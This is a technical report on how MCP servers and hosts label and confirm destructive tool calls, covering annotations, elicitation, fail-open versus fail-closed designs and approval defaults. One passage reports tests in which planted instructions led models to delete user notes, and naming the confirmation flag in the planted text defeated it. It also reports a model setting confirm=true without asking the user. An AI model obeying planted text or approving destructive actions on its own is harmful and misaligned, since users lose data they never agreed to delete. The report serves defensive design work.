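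The bottom two rows of the table change much less between the columns. Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of all tools, but usually on tools they also mark as read-only, where it has no meaning. It applies to only 12.9% of all tools. Servers declare 3.1% of all tools destructive and, by subtraction, about 10% capable of changes but not destructive. The second share is roughly three times the first, though some of the difference may come from tools like `send_payment` that count as additive updates under the schema.

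Under the defaults, tools with no hints also count as destructive, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of how many tools can do damage. Adding the tools with no hints to the 3.1% gives at least 29% of all tools, or at least 50% excluding the largest publisher's tools. A host that followed the defaults would therefore treat many tools as destructive, in most cases because the server had sent no label.

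Trofimov and Novikov left out servers that run only on the user's own machine, because probing them would have meant running other people's code. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 of these local servers at random from those the registry lists as packages on npm, a public store of JavaScript software, and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations.

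Measured with the same instrument, 41.5% of tools had lacked annotations in an earlier, hand-picked set of well-known servers. Afsar concludes that studies of popular servers make labelling look more common than it is. The random sample has a weakness too, because two servers account for 422 of its tools. But missing labels were also common when counted by server, with 122 of the 194 servers that offered tools labelling none of them.

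The other 72 had labelled every tool, and Afsar found no server that had labelled only some. When a server labels none of its tools, the host can't use labels to tell `list_notes` from `delete_note`, so it has to ask the user about both or neither. A developer who gets complaints about dialogs for harmless reads has a reason to drop the cautious default.

Afsar found no serious error in the required schema of any of the 2,766 tools, so carelessness with the format does not explain why many developers left out the optional annotations. The omissions matter more on local servers, which run with the permissions of the user's account.

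Both studies are snapshots of a registry that is changing quickly. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in mid-July 2026 and 24,135 in late August, so one large publisher joining or leaving could shift the shares again.

### Whether the labels are true

Neither study can show how often a label is wrong, because Trofimov and Novikov called no tools and Afsar called none that might have side effects. Trofimov and Novikov note that their census covers what servers declare rather than how the software behaves, and that comparing the two would require analyzing the implementations.

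This comparison would be harder for some labels than for others. A tester could run a supposedly read-only tool in a sandbox and compare the data before and after. Any change would disprove the label, but a tool could pass every test and still delete data when given certain arguments or after a certain date.

In the census, more than half of the tools were marked read-only and also had a `destructiveHint`, so a host that trusted these labels could skip the confirmation dialog for at least that many. If 1% of those read-only labels were false, about 500 tools would be changing data despite being marked read-only.

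The companies that run directories of approved servers have some evidence of errors. OpenAI's guidelines for plugin developers describe incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a rejection notice saying that one or more annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". Neither source gives an error rate for published servers, and OpenAI's guidelines don't separate false labels from missing ones.

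### What the Claude and ChatGPT directories require

Both directories require tool annotations, which the specification leaves optional. Anthropic's directory policy requires servers to provide all applicable annotations, in particular `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `title`. In its answers to developers' questions, Anthropic named missing annotations as the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 30% of rejections. The example in those answers puts `readOnlyHint` beside the tool's name, but the schema puts it inside an `annotations` object. A tool copied exactly from the example would therefore count as unannotated under the schema.

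According to Anthropic's review criteria, the labels determine automatic permissions in Claude, which can run read-only tools without confirmation of each call but always prompts before running destructive ones. Anthropic also asks for `destructiveHint` on tools that "modify or delete data", which is simpler than the schema's distinction between destructive and additive updates. The `send_payment` case should rarely come up, because the directory does not accept servers that transfer money unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise in writing.

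Anthropic's reviewers also reject any tool that can both read and write depending on an argument, because one label has to cover every call to it. The author has to split it into tools that each do one kind of thing, so that a single label can describe each one accurately. Ideally, Anthropic would like separate tools for creating, updating and deleting.

Anthropic requires the labels but doesn't check them as thoroughly. It scans each submission automatically and by default lists the server as a "Community" connector. Only servers selected for "Verified" review get a functional test of every tool. The tools run the same way under either listing, so an author's `readOnlyHint` can remove a dialog in Claude before any reviewer has tried the tool, although the policy provides for continuing reviews after listing.

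OpenAI requires more from the author at submission. In the forum post *MCP submission blocked*, a developer quotes the form's error message, which requires `readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint` to be true or false on every tool. The developer also cites OpenAI's reference as listing `idempotentHint` as optional. OpenAI's earlier guidelines for ChatGPT apps called for a detailed justification of each of the three required hints, and its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that the form would no longer accept submissions without explanations.

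Requiring authors to set each annotation explicitly gives reviewers a claim to compare with the tool's behaviour. It also prompts authors to think about each tool, though an author who fills in hundreds of fields from a template may not. A dishonest author can still write a false justification for a false label.

The rules apply only to servers that developers submit to the directory. Claude also accepts custom connectors from outside it, and their developers can still leave out every hint.

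## Can a server ask the user before it acts?

If a server's author can't count on the host to ask the user about a deletion, the author can have the server ask through elicitation. Before July 2026, the server did this by sending the client a request in the middle of a call and holding the connection open until the answer arrived. That was awkward for services that spread their traffic over many machines, because the machine that received the answer needed the details of a question sent by another. Supabase's head of product, quoted in the Model Context Protocol project's release post, gives this as the reason the company's server did not yet use elicitation.

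The July 2026 revision replaced this arrangement with repeated calls, which the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) page sets out.

### One deletion, message by message

Suppose a database server offers a tool called `drop_database`, and the model calls it on a database named `sales_2025`. The client sends an ordinary `tools/call` request. The server leaves the database alone and returns this:

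```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 11,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_drop": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Permanently delete sales_2025 and its 214 collections?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
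            },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "<sealed text>"
  }
}
```

The value `input_required` marks the call as unfinished. The host now shows the message with a checkbox. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* page, the client MUST make clear which server is asking, offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and let the user change the answers before sending them. If the user ticks the box and submits the form, the client repeats the call (the example leaves out the usual `_meta` fields):

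```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "drop_database",
    "arguments": { "database": "sales_2025" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_drop": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirm": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "<sealed text>"
  }
}
```

The server checks the answer, drops the database and returns a normal result.

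The `action` field has three possible values. `accept` means that the user submitted the form, `decline` that the user said no, and `cancel` that the user closed the dialog without choosing, for instance by pressing Escape. `drop_database` also has to check the form's content, because a user can submit the form with the box unticked. The client then sends `accept` with `"confirm": false`, and a server that checked only the action would delete the database. Clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in beforehand, so if `confirm` defaulted to `true`, the user would see the box already ticked.

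The `requestState` string lets the server recognise its own question without storing anything between the two calls. Because the string passes through the client, the server MUST treat it as possibly altered by an attacker, and MUST protect it against tampering if it affects what the server does. The Model Context Protocol also recommends that the protected text include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request. The digest prevents a client from reusing the state from a question about a test database in a call that deletes `sales_2025`.

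The standard server class in the official Python SDK does most of this by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's SDK guide, *Multi-round-trip requests*. It encrypts the state, ties it to the tool and its arguments, and rejects it after ten minutes. These checks don't prevent a client from reusing an approval within that time. If someone recreated `sales_2025` five minutes after the deletion, a client could send the same approval again and delete the new database, unless the server kept a record of used approvals.

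### Whose word the server has

Elicitation is a stronger check than a `confirm=true` argument because the model writes the tool's arguments, while the client writes the answer to an elicitation separately, in `inputResponses`. However, nothing in that answer proves that a person took part.

The Python guide's example client answers every question with a fixed `accept` and the name of a data centre region. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but an unattended program that copied the pattern would send the server the same message as a client whose user had read the question and clicked. The program would break the client's duty to let users review their answers, and the server couldn't detect it. Sealing the `requestState` doesn't help, since a valid seal only shows that the server asked the question.

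This is a limit of form mode, in which the question and the answer both pass through the client. Elicitation also has a URL mode, which takes the user to a web page that the server's operator controls. *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* (Barbettini and Dawson, 2025) proposed it for passwords, payments and permission to use other services, none of which should pass through the client. The client MUST show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading the page.

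For `drop_database`, the page could list the 214 collections and require the user to log in before pressing a delete button. An `accept` from the client would then mean only that the user had agreed to open the page. The server would learn from the page whether the user had pressed the button. The July 2026 revision removed the separate completion message, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, so the client learns the outcome by making the call again. If the user is still reading, the server can return another `input_required`.

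URL mode therefore gives the server its own evidence of a decision, provided the server checks who made it. The Model Context Protocol describes an attack in which one user, Alice, triggers an elicitation and tricks another user, Bob, into opening the link and completing it. The server MUST verify that the person using the page is the one whose call led to the question. Otherwise, Alice could obtain Bob's approval for a deletion he never asked for.

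The specification's examples of URL mode involve credentials and payments, but its description also covers "other sensitive or secure operations", so the specification doesn't rule out using it for a deletion. URL mode takes more work to build than a form, because the operator needs a web page and a login, and it requires a client that declares support for it. A client that sends an empty `elicitation` object, as in the earlier `delete_note` request, supports only forms.

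### The same tool in four designs

Some hosts don't support elicitation, and a server MUST NOT send a question to a client that hasn't declared support for it. The author of `drop_database` therefore needs a second plan. In simplified code, four common designs look like this:

```python
# 1. Proceeds (fail-open)
if host_can_ask and not user_accepts():
    return "Cancelled"
drop(database)

# 2. Refuses (fail-closed)
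if not host_can_ask:
    return error("This tool needs elicitation")
if not user_accepts():
    return "Cancelled"
drop(database)

# 3. Accepts a model-settable flag
if not confirm:
    return "To delete, repeat the call with confirm=true"
drop(database)

# 4. Uses an approval page outside the protocol
if not approved_on_our_site(database):
    return "Waiting for approval on our website"
drop(database)
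```

MongoDB's server, for example, uses elicitation to ask for confirmation before it runs tools such as `drop-database`, but MongoDB's *Security, Governance, and Auditability* page warns that the server runs these tools without confirmation if the host doesn't support elicitation. This behaviour is deliberate. A copy of the code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, includes an automated test that `drop-database` goes ahead in this case. (MongoDB's remote server still follows the November 2025 revision, so its messages differ from those above.)

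Harness sells tools for building and releasing software. According to its *Approvals and safety* page, on a host without elicitation its server blocks `harness_delete` but runs `harness_create`, `harness_update` and `harness_execute` without a dialog. The page's opening states that the server stops an operation when it can't get confirmation, but according to the page's later details, this is true only of deletion. Treating deletion differently from the other operations is also debatable, because an update can overwrite something valuable and the effect of an execution depends on what it runs.

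A confirmation flag works on every host because it is an ordinary part of the tool call. In a server by the developer cappylab, the flag is an argument called `__confirm`. The server reads it before checking the other arguments against the tool's schema, so one check covers every destructive tool. MainWP, which makes software for managing many WordPress sites, has a more elaborate version with tokens that are each valid for a single operation. The model is instructed to describe what will happen and get the user's explicit approval before using the token, but it may skip this step if it has misread the task or followed a planted instruction.

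Yao and colleagues tested how models treat a confirmation flag, using a version of their notes server that would not delete anything without `confirm=true`. In 135 of the 160 runs where the user had asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first call, before the server had asked for it and without asking the user. It seems to have treated the flag as just another field to fill in. The same model never deleted the note named in the planted instruction.

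The flag stopped some unwanted deletions. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, the other models tried to delete the tax records 169 times and succeeded 127 times. Without a flag, all 180 attempts succeeded. The effect varied a lot by model. Mistral Small succeeded in 17 of 35 attempts and Qwen3.7-Flash in 51 of 52. An attacker can remove most of the benefit by naming the flag in the planted text. When the text named it, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded.

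An approval page outside the protocol resembles URL mode but works on any host, including one that doesn't support elicitation. The server returns an ordinary result with a message that a request is waiting, and the user approves it on the service's website. The user has to leave the conversation to do this, and the call has to be made again afterwards.

A server can also combine designs, for example by asking the user when the host can relay the question and accepting a flag when it can't. In the documentation for an MCP toolkit by Nuxt, a web framework, one sample ends the call when the host can't show a form and another reports "falling back to defaults", so developers who learn from the samples may pick up either approach. Falling back is harmless for a tool that asks which colour to use, but if `drop_database` did it, its developer would have to make sure the default was to leave the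 database alone.

### Whether anything obliges a server to refuse

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol defines an error code that suits the fail-closed design. Under the protocol's base rules, if processing a request requires a capability that the client did not declare, the server MUST return `MissingRequiredClientCapability`, with code -32021 and a list of the missing capabilities. This is more useful than a plain-text refusal because the host's software can recognise the code and tell the user which feature the tool needs.

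The rule applies only if the request *requires* the capability, and the server's author decides whether it does. The author of a fail-open tool can argue that `drop_database` doesn't require elicitation because the tool runs without it. If a deletion needs a person's approval on one host, it seems reasonable that it should need approval on every host, but the specification doesn't include that principle.

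The elicitation rules don't require a server to refuse to act without the user's approval either. Servers MUST "handle" cases where the user declines or cancels, or where the client fails to process the question, but the page doesn't define handling as refusing. It suggests offering alternatives after a decline and perhaps asking again after a cancellation. Running the deletion after an explicit no would plainly defeat the purpose of asking, but running it because the user couldn't be asked breaks no stated rule.

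The new pattern is safer when the client doesn't answer. The call ends when the server returns its question, so the database stays intact if the client never calls again. In the Python SDK, a client with no handler for questions stops at this point with the error "Elicitation not supported". A tool on the new pattern therefore proceeds without the user's answer mainly when its author has written code to skip the question.

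### How often servers confirm destructive calls

In a study published in November 2026, Yao and colleagues read the code of 1,000 repositories from the official MCP registry to find out which designs server authors choose. The registry linked to 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these, the researchers took the 200 with the most stars and drew 800 at random from the rest. They read the code without running it.

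A rule-based program picked out tools that looked destructive, for example because their names contained "delete" or "send". The researchers drew 366 of these tools, and two language models from different companies independently judged whether each was destructive and how it confirmed a call. A third model settled disagreements. The researchers then sorted the 269 tools judged destructive into five tiers, T0 to T4, by the strongest confirmation in the server's default setup. The shares below are weighted estimates for all destructive tools in the registry's eligible repositories, with 95% intervals where the study gives them.

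| Tier | What happens by default | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The tool runs, and the server sends no destructive label | 70% (43–88) |
| T1 | The tool runs, but the server labels it destructive | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | The model can satisfy the check, for example with a flag | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| T3 | The server asks the user if it can, and otherwise runs the tool | 0.2% |
| T4 | The tool runs only after a person has answered | 0.5% |

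The main finding is that an estimated 90% of destructive tools, those in T0 and T1, have no confirmation on the server's side (95% interval 82% to 95%). Most of the rest use a flag. T3 and T4 together make up about 0.7%, but the share of tools that can ask a person is higher because T2 includes tools that ask the user if the host can relay the question and otherwise accept a flag.

As a check on the models, two human annotators labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels. They agreed with the models on the tier of 58 tools. They were sure whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had labelled an action destructive that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The tiers therefore look dependable, but the set of destructive tools is probably somewhat too large.

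A bigger uncertainty comes from the program that picked out the tools. In 40 repositories that the researchers reviewed in full, it had missed 83% of the destructive tools, often because the author had registered them in an unusual way. The researchers added the missed tools to the estimate, which raised it considerably. Among the flagged tools alone, one of their weightings puts T0 and T1 at 75%. The lower figure is unsurprising, because the program also flagged tools whose code called a confirmation check, which made those tools easier to find.

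The 90% figure depends heavily on 40 repositories. It is still fairly stable, staying between 87% and 91% when any one of the repositories with missed tools is left out. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with wide intervals.

Elicitation was so rare that the researchers could read every case. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mentioned it, and 19 had tools that used it by default before a destructive action. These 19 contained 168 such tools:

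| When the host cannot relay the question | Tools |
|---|---|
| The tool falls back to a flag the model can set | 100 |
| The tool proceeds | 30 |
| The tool refuses | 38 |

So most authors who built a question for the user still let the tool run without an answer. One author with many tools could distort these counts, but 13 of the 19 repositories contain at least one such tool. The most common choice is to fall back to a flag. On a host without elicitation, this leaves the decision with the model, even though it looks stricter than proceeding.

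### The reasons server authors give

Some server developers let their tools run without confirmation because they expect the host to ask the user. A plugin for QGIS, a free mapping program, connects it to an MCP server whose tools can delete map features and run arbitrary code. The server skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to developer notes quoted by Yao and colleagues. It stopped asking by default in version 0.11.0, uploaded on 7 August, according to the QGIS plugin directory (2026). According to the release notes, a user had reported being prompted twice, and setting `QGIS_MCP_AUTO_CONFIRM=0` restores the server's prompt.

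The complaint was fair, but turning the confirmation off by default also affects people whose host doesn't prompt them. Cline and LibreChat, two hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, don't prompt before ordinary tool calls by default, so a user who connects the server to either of them isn't asked by the host or the server. The developer could have kept the confirmation on and told annoyed users how to switch it off. An unwanted confirmation takes one extra click, but without one users may lose their data, and they have no reason to look for the setting until that happens.

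The operator of a server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can set rules for which actions need confirmation. If elicitation is unavailable, the server proceeds by default, even though the missing capability doesn't show whether the host has asked the user. Gemini CLI and the code editor Zed lack elicitation but have their own confirmation dialogs, while Cline and LibreChat have neither by default.

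A better argument for proceeding is that refusal makes the tool useless on many hosts and in unattended work. An operator who runs a nightly clean-up job may have good reasons to let it delete things. But the operator can choose that explicitly, as Harness allows by letting operators set a level of risk below which its server doesn't ask. By default the server asks about everything, and a single session can make the setting stricter but not looser. Setting the level to `all` skips the question even for deletions, but then a person has decided to accept the risk. With a tool that proceeds whenever it can't ask, whether the user gets asked depends on which host they installed.

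Couchbase, another database company, leaves both decisions to the operator in its *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*. By default, its server doesn't ask the user to confirm any tool call. The operator must list the tools that need confirmation in a setting, and even those run without it on a host that doesn't support elicitation. Under the rules Yao and colleagues used, a confirmation that is off by default counts as absent.

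### Limits that need no answer

A server can also make deletion impossible, which works on every host and doesn't depend on anyone reading a dialog. One way is to give deletion its own OAuth scope. A read-only mode is simpler for the user. In the read-only mode of Harness' server, the model can list and fetch things but can't create, update, delete or execute anything, so a planted instruction to delete a project would fail however well it was worded.

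GitHub also offers a read-only mode, and about 17% of its users have turned it on, according to the Model Context Protocol project's March 2026 post on annotations. That is a substantial share for an optional restriction, but it leaves most users without the protection. Many of them presumably want the model to write something, such as a comment or a code change, so a mode that blocks all writing doesn't suit them.

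Some servers allow finer control. MongoDB lets operators disable whole categories of tools, so a team could remove the tools that delete data and keep those that create it. The documentation for OKD, a community version of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, describes a setting that limits a server to a named list of tools. Its example allows listing and reading but no changes.

Such limits can fail if they rely on a tool's name or label. MongoDB's `aggregate` tool is labelled read-only because people mostly use it to run queries, but a query can include a stage that replaces a collection's entire contents with its results. Hiding every tool labelled as a writer would leave `aggregate` available. MongoDB therefore recommends limiting the account's permissions instead. If the account can only read, the model can still call `aggregate`, but the database rejects the write. Confirmations have the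 same gap. Couchbase warns that an operator who requires confirmation for `delete_document_by_id` won't be asked if the model deletes the document through the general query tool.

Account permissions are often broader than the task requires. A person who connects a host to MongoDB's cloud service can't grant only part of their access, so the model can do anything their role allows unless their organisation has set AI access to read-only. An automated agent with its own service account can have a much narrower role.

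A preview helps with a different problem by showing what a call would do before it runs. For `drop_database`, it could list the collections and the date of the last backup. It limits the model only if the model can't take the next step itself. Many servers give the tool a `dry_run` argument that defaults to true, but the model can set it to false, so Yao and colleagues place such tools in T2 with the other flags. If the tool can only produce the preview, and the user has to delete the database in the service's own console, the decision stays with a person.

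## What do host applications do by default?

The developer of the QGIS plugin turned off the server's confirmation because they assumed that hosts ask the user before destructive calls. Yao and colleagues checked how often that is true by reading the source code of 41 open-source hosts, mostly the popular projects in each category. For each host, they traced an ordinary tool call from the model's output to the request sent to the server, assuming a fresh installation with default settings and a user at the keyboard. The hosts include 25 applications, such as coding agents, chat programs and workflow platforms, and 16 SDKs for building agent programs.

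### What 41 hosts do with an ordinary call

| Default for an ordinary tool call | Applications | Agent SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| The host asks or not, depending on annotations | 1 | 0 |
| A model decides whether the call runs | 1 | 0 |
| The call runs with no approval step | 16 | 16 |

Of the 41 hosts, 32 would send a `delete_note` call to the server without asking the user. The seven that ask are VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Kimi Code CLI, Continue and Jan. VS Code skips the question for tools marked read-only and for servers that run in a sandbox, and Crush skips it for five tools from a Docker gateway. Of the other two hosts, Codex CLI decides whether to ask based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code uses a classifier, a model that judges calls in place of the user.

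Approval steps are much more common in command-line tools and code editors than in other applications. The paper lists 11 applications in the first group, and all but three of them (opencode, Cline and Kilo Code) have an approval step. Of the other 14 applications, only Jan has one. Coding agents run shell commands on the developer's own machine, so their makers may have needed an approval dialog anyway and could reuse it for MCP tools.

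Three of the 32 hosts without an approval step have narrower checks. LobeHub asks the user about blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files. Cherry Studio asks about certain tools on its own built-in file server, and Kilo Code asks only in its "plan" and "ask" modes. None of these checks would catch an ordinary delete call to a server the user had added.

A server's `destructiveHint` had no effect on 39 of the 41 hosts. Some of these ask the user for confirmation with or without the hint, and the rest ignore it. Of the other two, Codex CLI acts on the hint, and in Qwen Code the classifier decides. A server author who labels `delete_note` as destructive therefore gives the user no extra protection on almost all of the hosts.

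Elicitation rarely makes up for a missing approval step. Of the 32 hosts without one, only six show a server's questions to the user by default: opencode, fast-agent, Cherry Studio, Goose, Hugging Face's chat-ui and Open WebUI. Another six can do so if the application's developer writes a handler. Nineteen don't support elicitation, and Microsoft's AutoGen rejects every question unless the developer supplies a handler.

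Of the seven hosts that do ask the user, only VS Code supports elicitation, so the other six can't relay a server's question. On those six, a fail-closed server would refuse even after the user had said yes to the host.

AI coding agents did the tracing behind these counts, and two checks support their results. A second agent from a different company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. The researchers also ran seven hosts against their test server. The approval behaviour matched the source code each time, and the only mismatch was that the released version of opencode did not yet have the elicitation support found in its code.

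The counts cover only open-source hosts. Yao and colleagues also coded seven closed-source applications from their documentation, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Including them adds almost no unapproved calls to the combined totals, which implies that the researchers found an approval step or some other check on nearly every path. The figure of 32 in 41 is therefore a poor guide to closed-source products.

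### Why an earlier study found approval steps more often

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, from July 2026, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi found a blocking approval step in 638 of 1,714 applications (37.2%). Yao and colleagues found a rule-based prompt by default in only 8 of 41 hosts (20%). Much of the difference arises because Yao and colleagues included SDKs, which Majeed and colleagues left out. Of the 25 applications in Yao and colleagues' sample, 8 (32%) have such a prompt.

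The two studies also measured different things. Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub for MCP applications with at least ten stars. They used a language model to check whether each project's README and up to 20 files chosen by keyword clearly showed a step that holds a tool call until the user responds. Yao and colleagues examined whether such a step lies on the path a call takes under default settings. An approval dialog that is switched off by default could count in the first study but not in the second.

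The two studies describe the chat application 5ire differently. Majeed and colleagues use it as an example of an application that asks before each tool call and lets the user answer "always", "never" or "only once". Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The application may have changed between the two studies, or the dialog may depend on a setting.

The keyword method can also miss approval steps, because the relevant code may be in a file the model never read. In a small trial, Majeed and colleagues found that cutting the number of files from 20 to 10 left out some of the deciding evidence. In a random sample of 30 applications, however, the classifications matched the researchers' own labels in 96.5% of the cases they checked.

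The types of software differ too. About 22% of the applications in the larger study are tools for building or testing AI systems, and about 10% are infrastructure such as proxies, which may have no user to ask. Yao and colleagues chose popular projects, so their results apply more to widely used software than to the many small projects on GitHub.

Majeed and colleagues also found that 77.2% of applications let the user switch servers or tools on and off, and 90.8% keep logs. The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, is both of these controls without an approval step. Users of these applications can disable `delete_note`, but while it is enabled, the model can delete any note without their approval. Another 20.0% have neither an approval step nor a way to switch tools off.

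### The rules of individual hosts

The details vary considerably among three coding hosts. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, and Yao and colleagues' tests of Codex CLI.

| Host | What triggers a prompt by default | What a saved approval covers | With no user present | Do annotations count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
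| Codex CLI | Any tool whose labels don't mark it as safe | One tool until the session ends, for some connectors | Refuses calls that need approval | Yes, and a destructive label always leads to a prompt |
| VS Code | Any tool not already approved | One tool or a whole server | Autopilot mode approves every call | The read-only hint counts in older sessions, but authors shouldn't rely on it in newer ones |
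| Claude Code | Repeated blocks by the classifier, or a rule that requires a prompt | One tool or a whole server | Refuses in scripted runs unless someone approved the call in advance | A separate mark from the server can force a prompt |

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. According to Yao and colleagues, it runs a tool without asking the user if the server labels the tool non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. So Codex would run `list_notes` without asking, and also `add_note` if its author had labelled it non-destructive and closed-world. It would ask about `delete_note`, and also about a `send_payment` tool labelled non-destructive, because a payment reaches an outside system. A host that checked only `destructiveHint` would run `send_payment` without asking.

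If a server labels the same tool both read-only and destructive, OpenAI treats the tool as destructive. This is the cautious choice, but it doesn't help if every label wrongly suggests the tool is safe.

Codex later gained a stricter setting called "writes", which lets reads run without asking but prompts the user before writes. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, explains that a tool with no labels also triggers a prompt in this mode, because Codex falls back on the specification's cautious defaults. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, also by Vaughan, describes a setting that lets users block every tool labelled destructive for a given app instead of being asked about each one.

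Microsoft is replacing one agent system in VS Code with another, and the two treat annotations differently. In the older system, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, `readOnlyHint` affects whether the user sees a prompt before a call, and `openWorldHint` affects whether the user reviews the result. For the newer system, Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns server authors not to assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". The exemption that Yao and colleagues found for read-only tools may therefore not apply in the newer system.

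Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer prompts the user to approve most actions by default. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions now start in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The user can switch to manual mode, which requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Earlier versions started in manual mode, so whether a tool call produces a prompt may depend on the version and settings.

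Server authors can make Claude Code prompt the user, even for a tool the user has already allowed, by setting a field called `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction` on that tool. As with the one-way rule for labels, the server can add a prompt but can't remove one. The field is Anthropic's own and not a standard annotation, so server authors can't count on other hosts to honour it.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has the simplest rule of the group. Yao and colleagues found that it prompts the user before every MCP call, whether or not the tool is labeled destructive. Users can turn off the prompts for a server's tools with that server's `trust` setting in the configuration.

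In the Claude apps, including Claude Desktop, the labels matter more because a read-only label can remove the prompt. ChatGPT also uses the read-only hint. Dumbris reported in *MCP Tool Annotations* that ChatGPT's developer mode uses the hint to mark each tool "READ" or "WRITE", and shows "WRITE" if the server left the hint out. A false `readOnlyHint` would therefore show the user a false "READ" badge.

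### What "always allow" covers

Approval dialogs usually let the user skip future prompts. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the documentation for another coding agent, lists a typical set of options, in which the user can allow a single call, allow the tool for the rest of the chat, or allow it permanently on that machine.

For MCP tools, these approvals generally apply to a tool regardless of its arguments. Vaughan reports that Codex stores a remembered approval under the names of the server, the connector and the tool. In VS Code, a user can approve one tool or tick a box to approve everything from a server. A Claude Code rule can also name one tool or all of a server's tools, but a settings file can't limit an MCP rule to certain arguments.

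If a user chooses "always allow" when the model tries to delete a note titled "old draft", the host then has permission to delete the note "tax records 2025" without first showing the user its title. The risk is greater with a tool like `execute_sql`, where one approval would cover every later query, including one that drops a table.

Hosts can offer more precise approvals for their built-in tools than for MCP tools. VS Code lets the user approve a particular command prefix, such as `npm run build`, or a single website or folder. This is probably partly because the host's developer knows how commands and file paths work, but not how an MCP server uses its tools' arguments.

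Some hosts let users or organisations prevent saved approvals. In VS Code, a user can mark a tool so that its dialog never offers automatic approval. Organisations can require approval for particular tools from Anthropic's connectors. Where that requirement applies in Claude Code, the application prompts on every call, even if the user has turned other prompts off.

Saved approvals can also apply more widely than the user expects. In Snowflake's agent, the approval mode applies to the whole machine, so changing it in one chat changes it in every project. A copied configuration can also allow more than the user expects. Zed is one of the seven hosts that ask for approval, but the first example in its *Tool Permissions* sets the default for tools to `allow`, so a user who pasted it would lose many of those prompts.

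A shared repository could also carry permissive settings, and people often open one without reading its configuration. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a repository can't approve its own MCP servers in a folder the user hasn't trusted, and a project's settings file can't start a session in auto mode or turn off all prompts. The user has to make these choices outside the repository.

### What happens when nobody is there to answer

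If a call needs approval during an unattended run, the host can refuse it, run it or let a model decide, and there are real examples of each.

In Yao and colleagues' tests, Codex CLI refused all three versions of the deletion when run without an interactive user, because nobody could approve it. Claude Code also refuses in scripted runs unless someone has approved the call in advance, for example with a permission rule, or has supplied code that answers approval requests. This keeps the notes safe, but a scheduled clean-up job will fail until someone writes the rule.

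Crush asks for approval when a user is present but approves tool calls automatically in non-interactive runs. VS Code's Autopilot mode also approves every tool call, but the user must first select it and accept a warning about destructive actions. A Crush user who is used to prompts, however, may not expect them to disappear when the same task runs from a script.

Some of Claude Code's cloud sessions leave approval decisions to a model. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a preview feature that lets an outside event, such as activity on GitHub, start a session. The session acts under the user's identity, includes all the user's connected services by default, and starts in auto mode where that is available. The handbook recommends requiring a person's confirmation before payments, destructive deletions and several other actions.

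Unattended modes also affect servers that ask the user questions. VS Code cancels these elicitation requests in Autopilot, and Microsoft advises server authors not to continue the action when a request is cancelled. A `drop_database` tool that follows this advice would not drop the database.

According to *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), the Codex option that bypasses approvals and the sandbox also approves all elicitation requests automatically. The user must choose this option, whose name includes "dangerously", but the server then receives confirmation for a question that nobody saw.

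A time limit on a permission prompt is a compromise between waiting forever and refusing at once. In auto mode, when Claude Code detects a shell command that would delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, it shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, it refuses the command and the agent continues with other work. A host could treat destructive MCP calls the same way.

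### Why developer kits leave approval to the application's author

All 16 SDKs in Yao and colleagues' study run tool calls without an approval step by default. Seven of them, including the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's ADK, have an approval option the developer can turn on. Five others let the developer insert code before each call, which could ask the user for approval. The remaining four provide neither.

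The main argument for this default is that an SDK has no user interface. The same library might run inside a chat program, a company's web service or a nightly job. Its maintainers can't know whether a user is present, what a dialog should look like, or whether an employee other than the user should approve the call, but the application's author can. A similar argument applies to workflow platforms such as n8n and Dify, where the person who builds a workflow decides in advance which steps it will take.

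An SDK can't ask the user to approve a tool call because it has no interface, but that doesn't explain why it runs the call anyway. It could block any tool that isn't labelled read-only until the developer writes an approval function or explicitly chooses to do without one.

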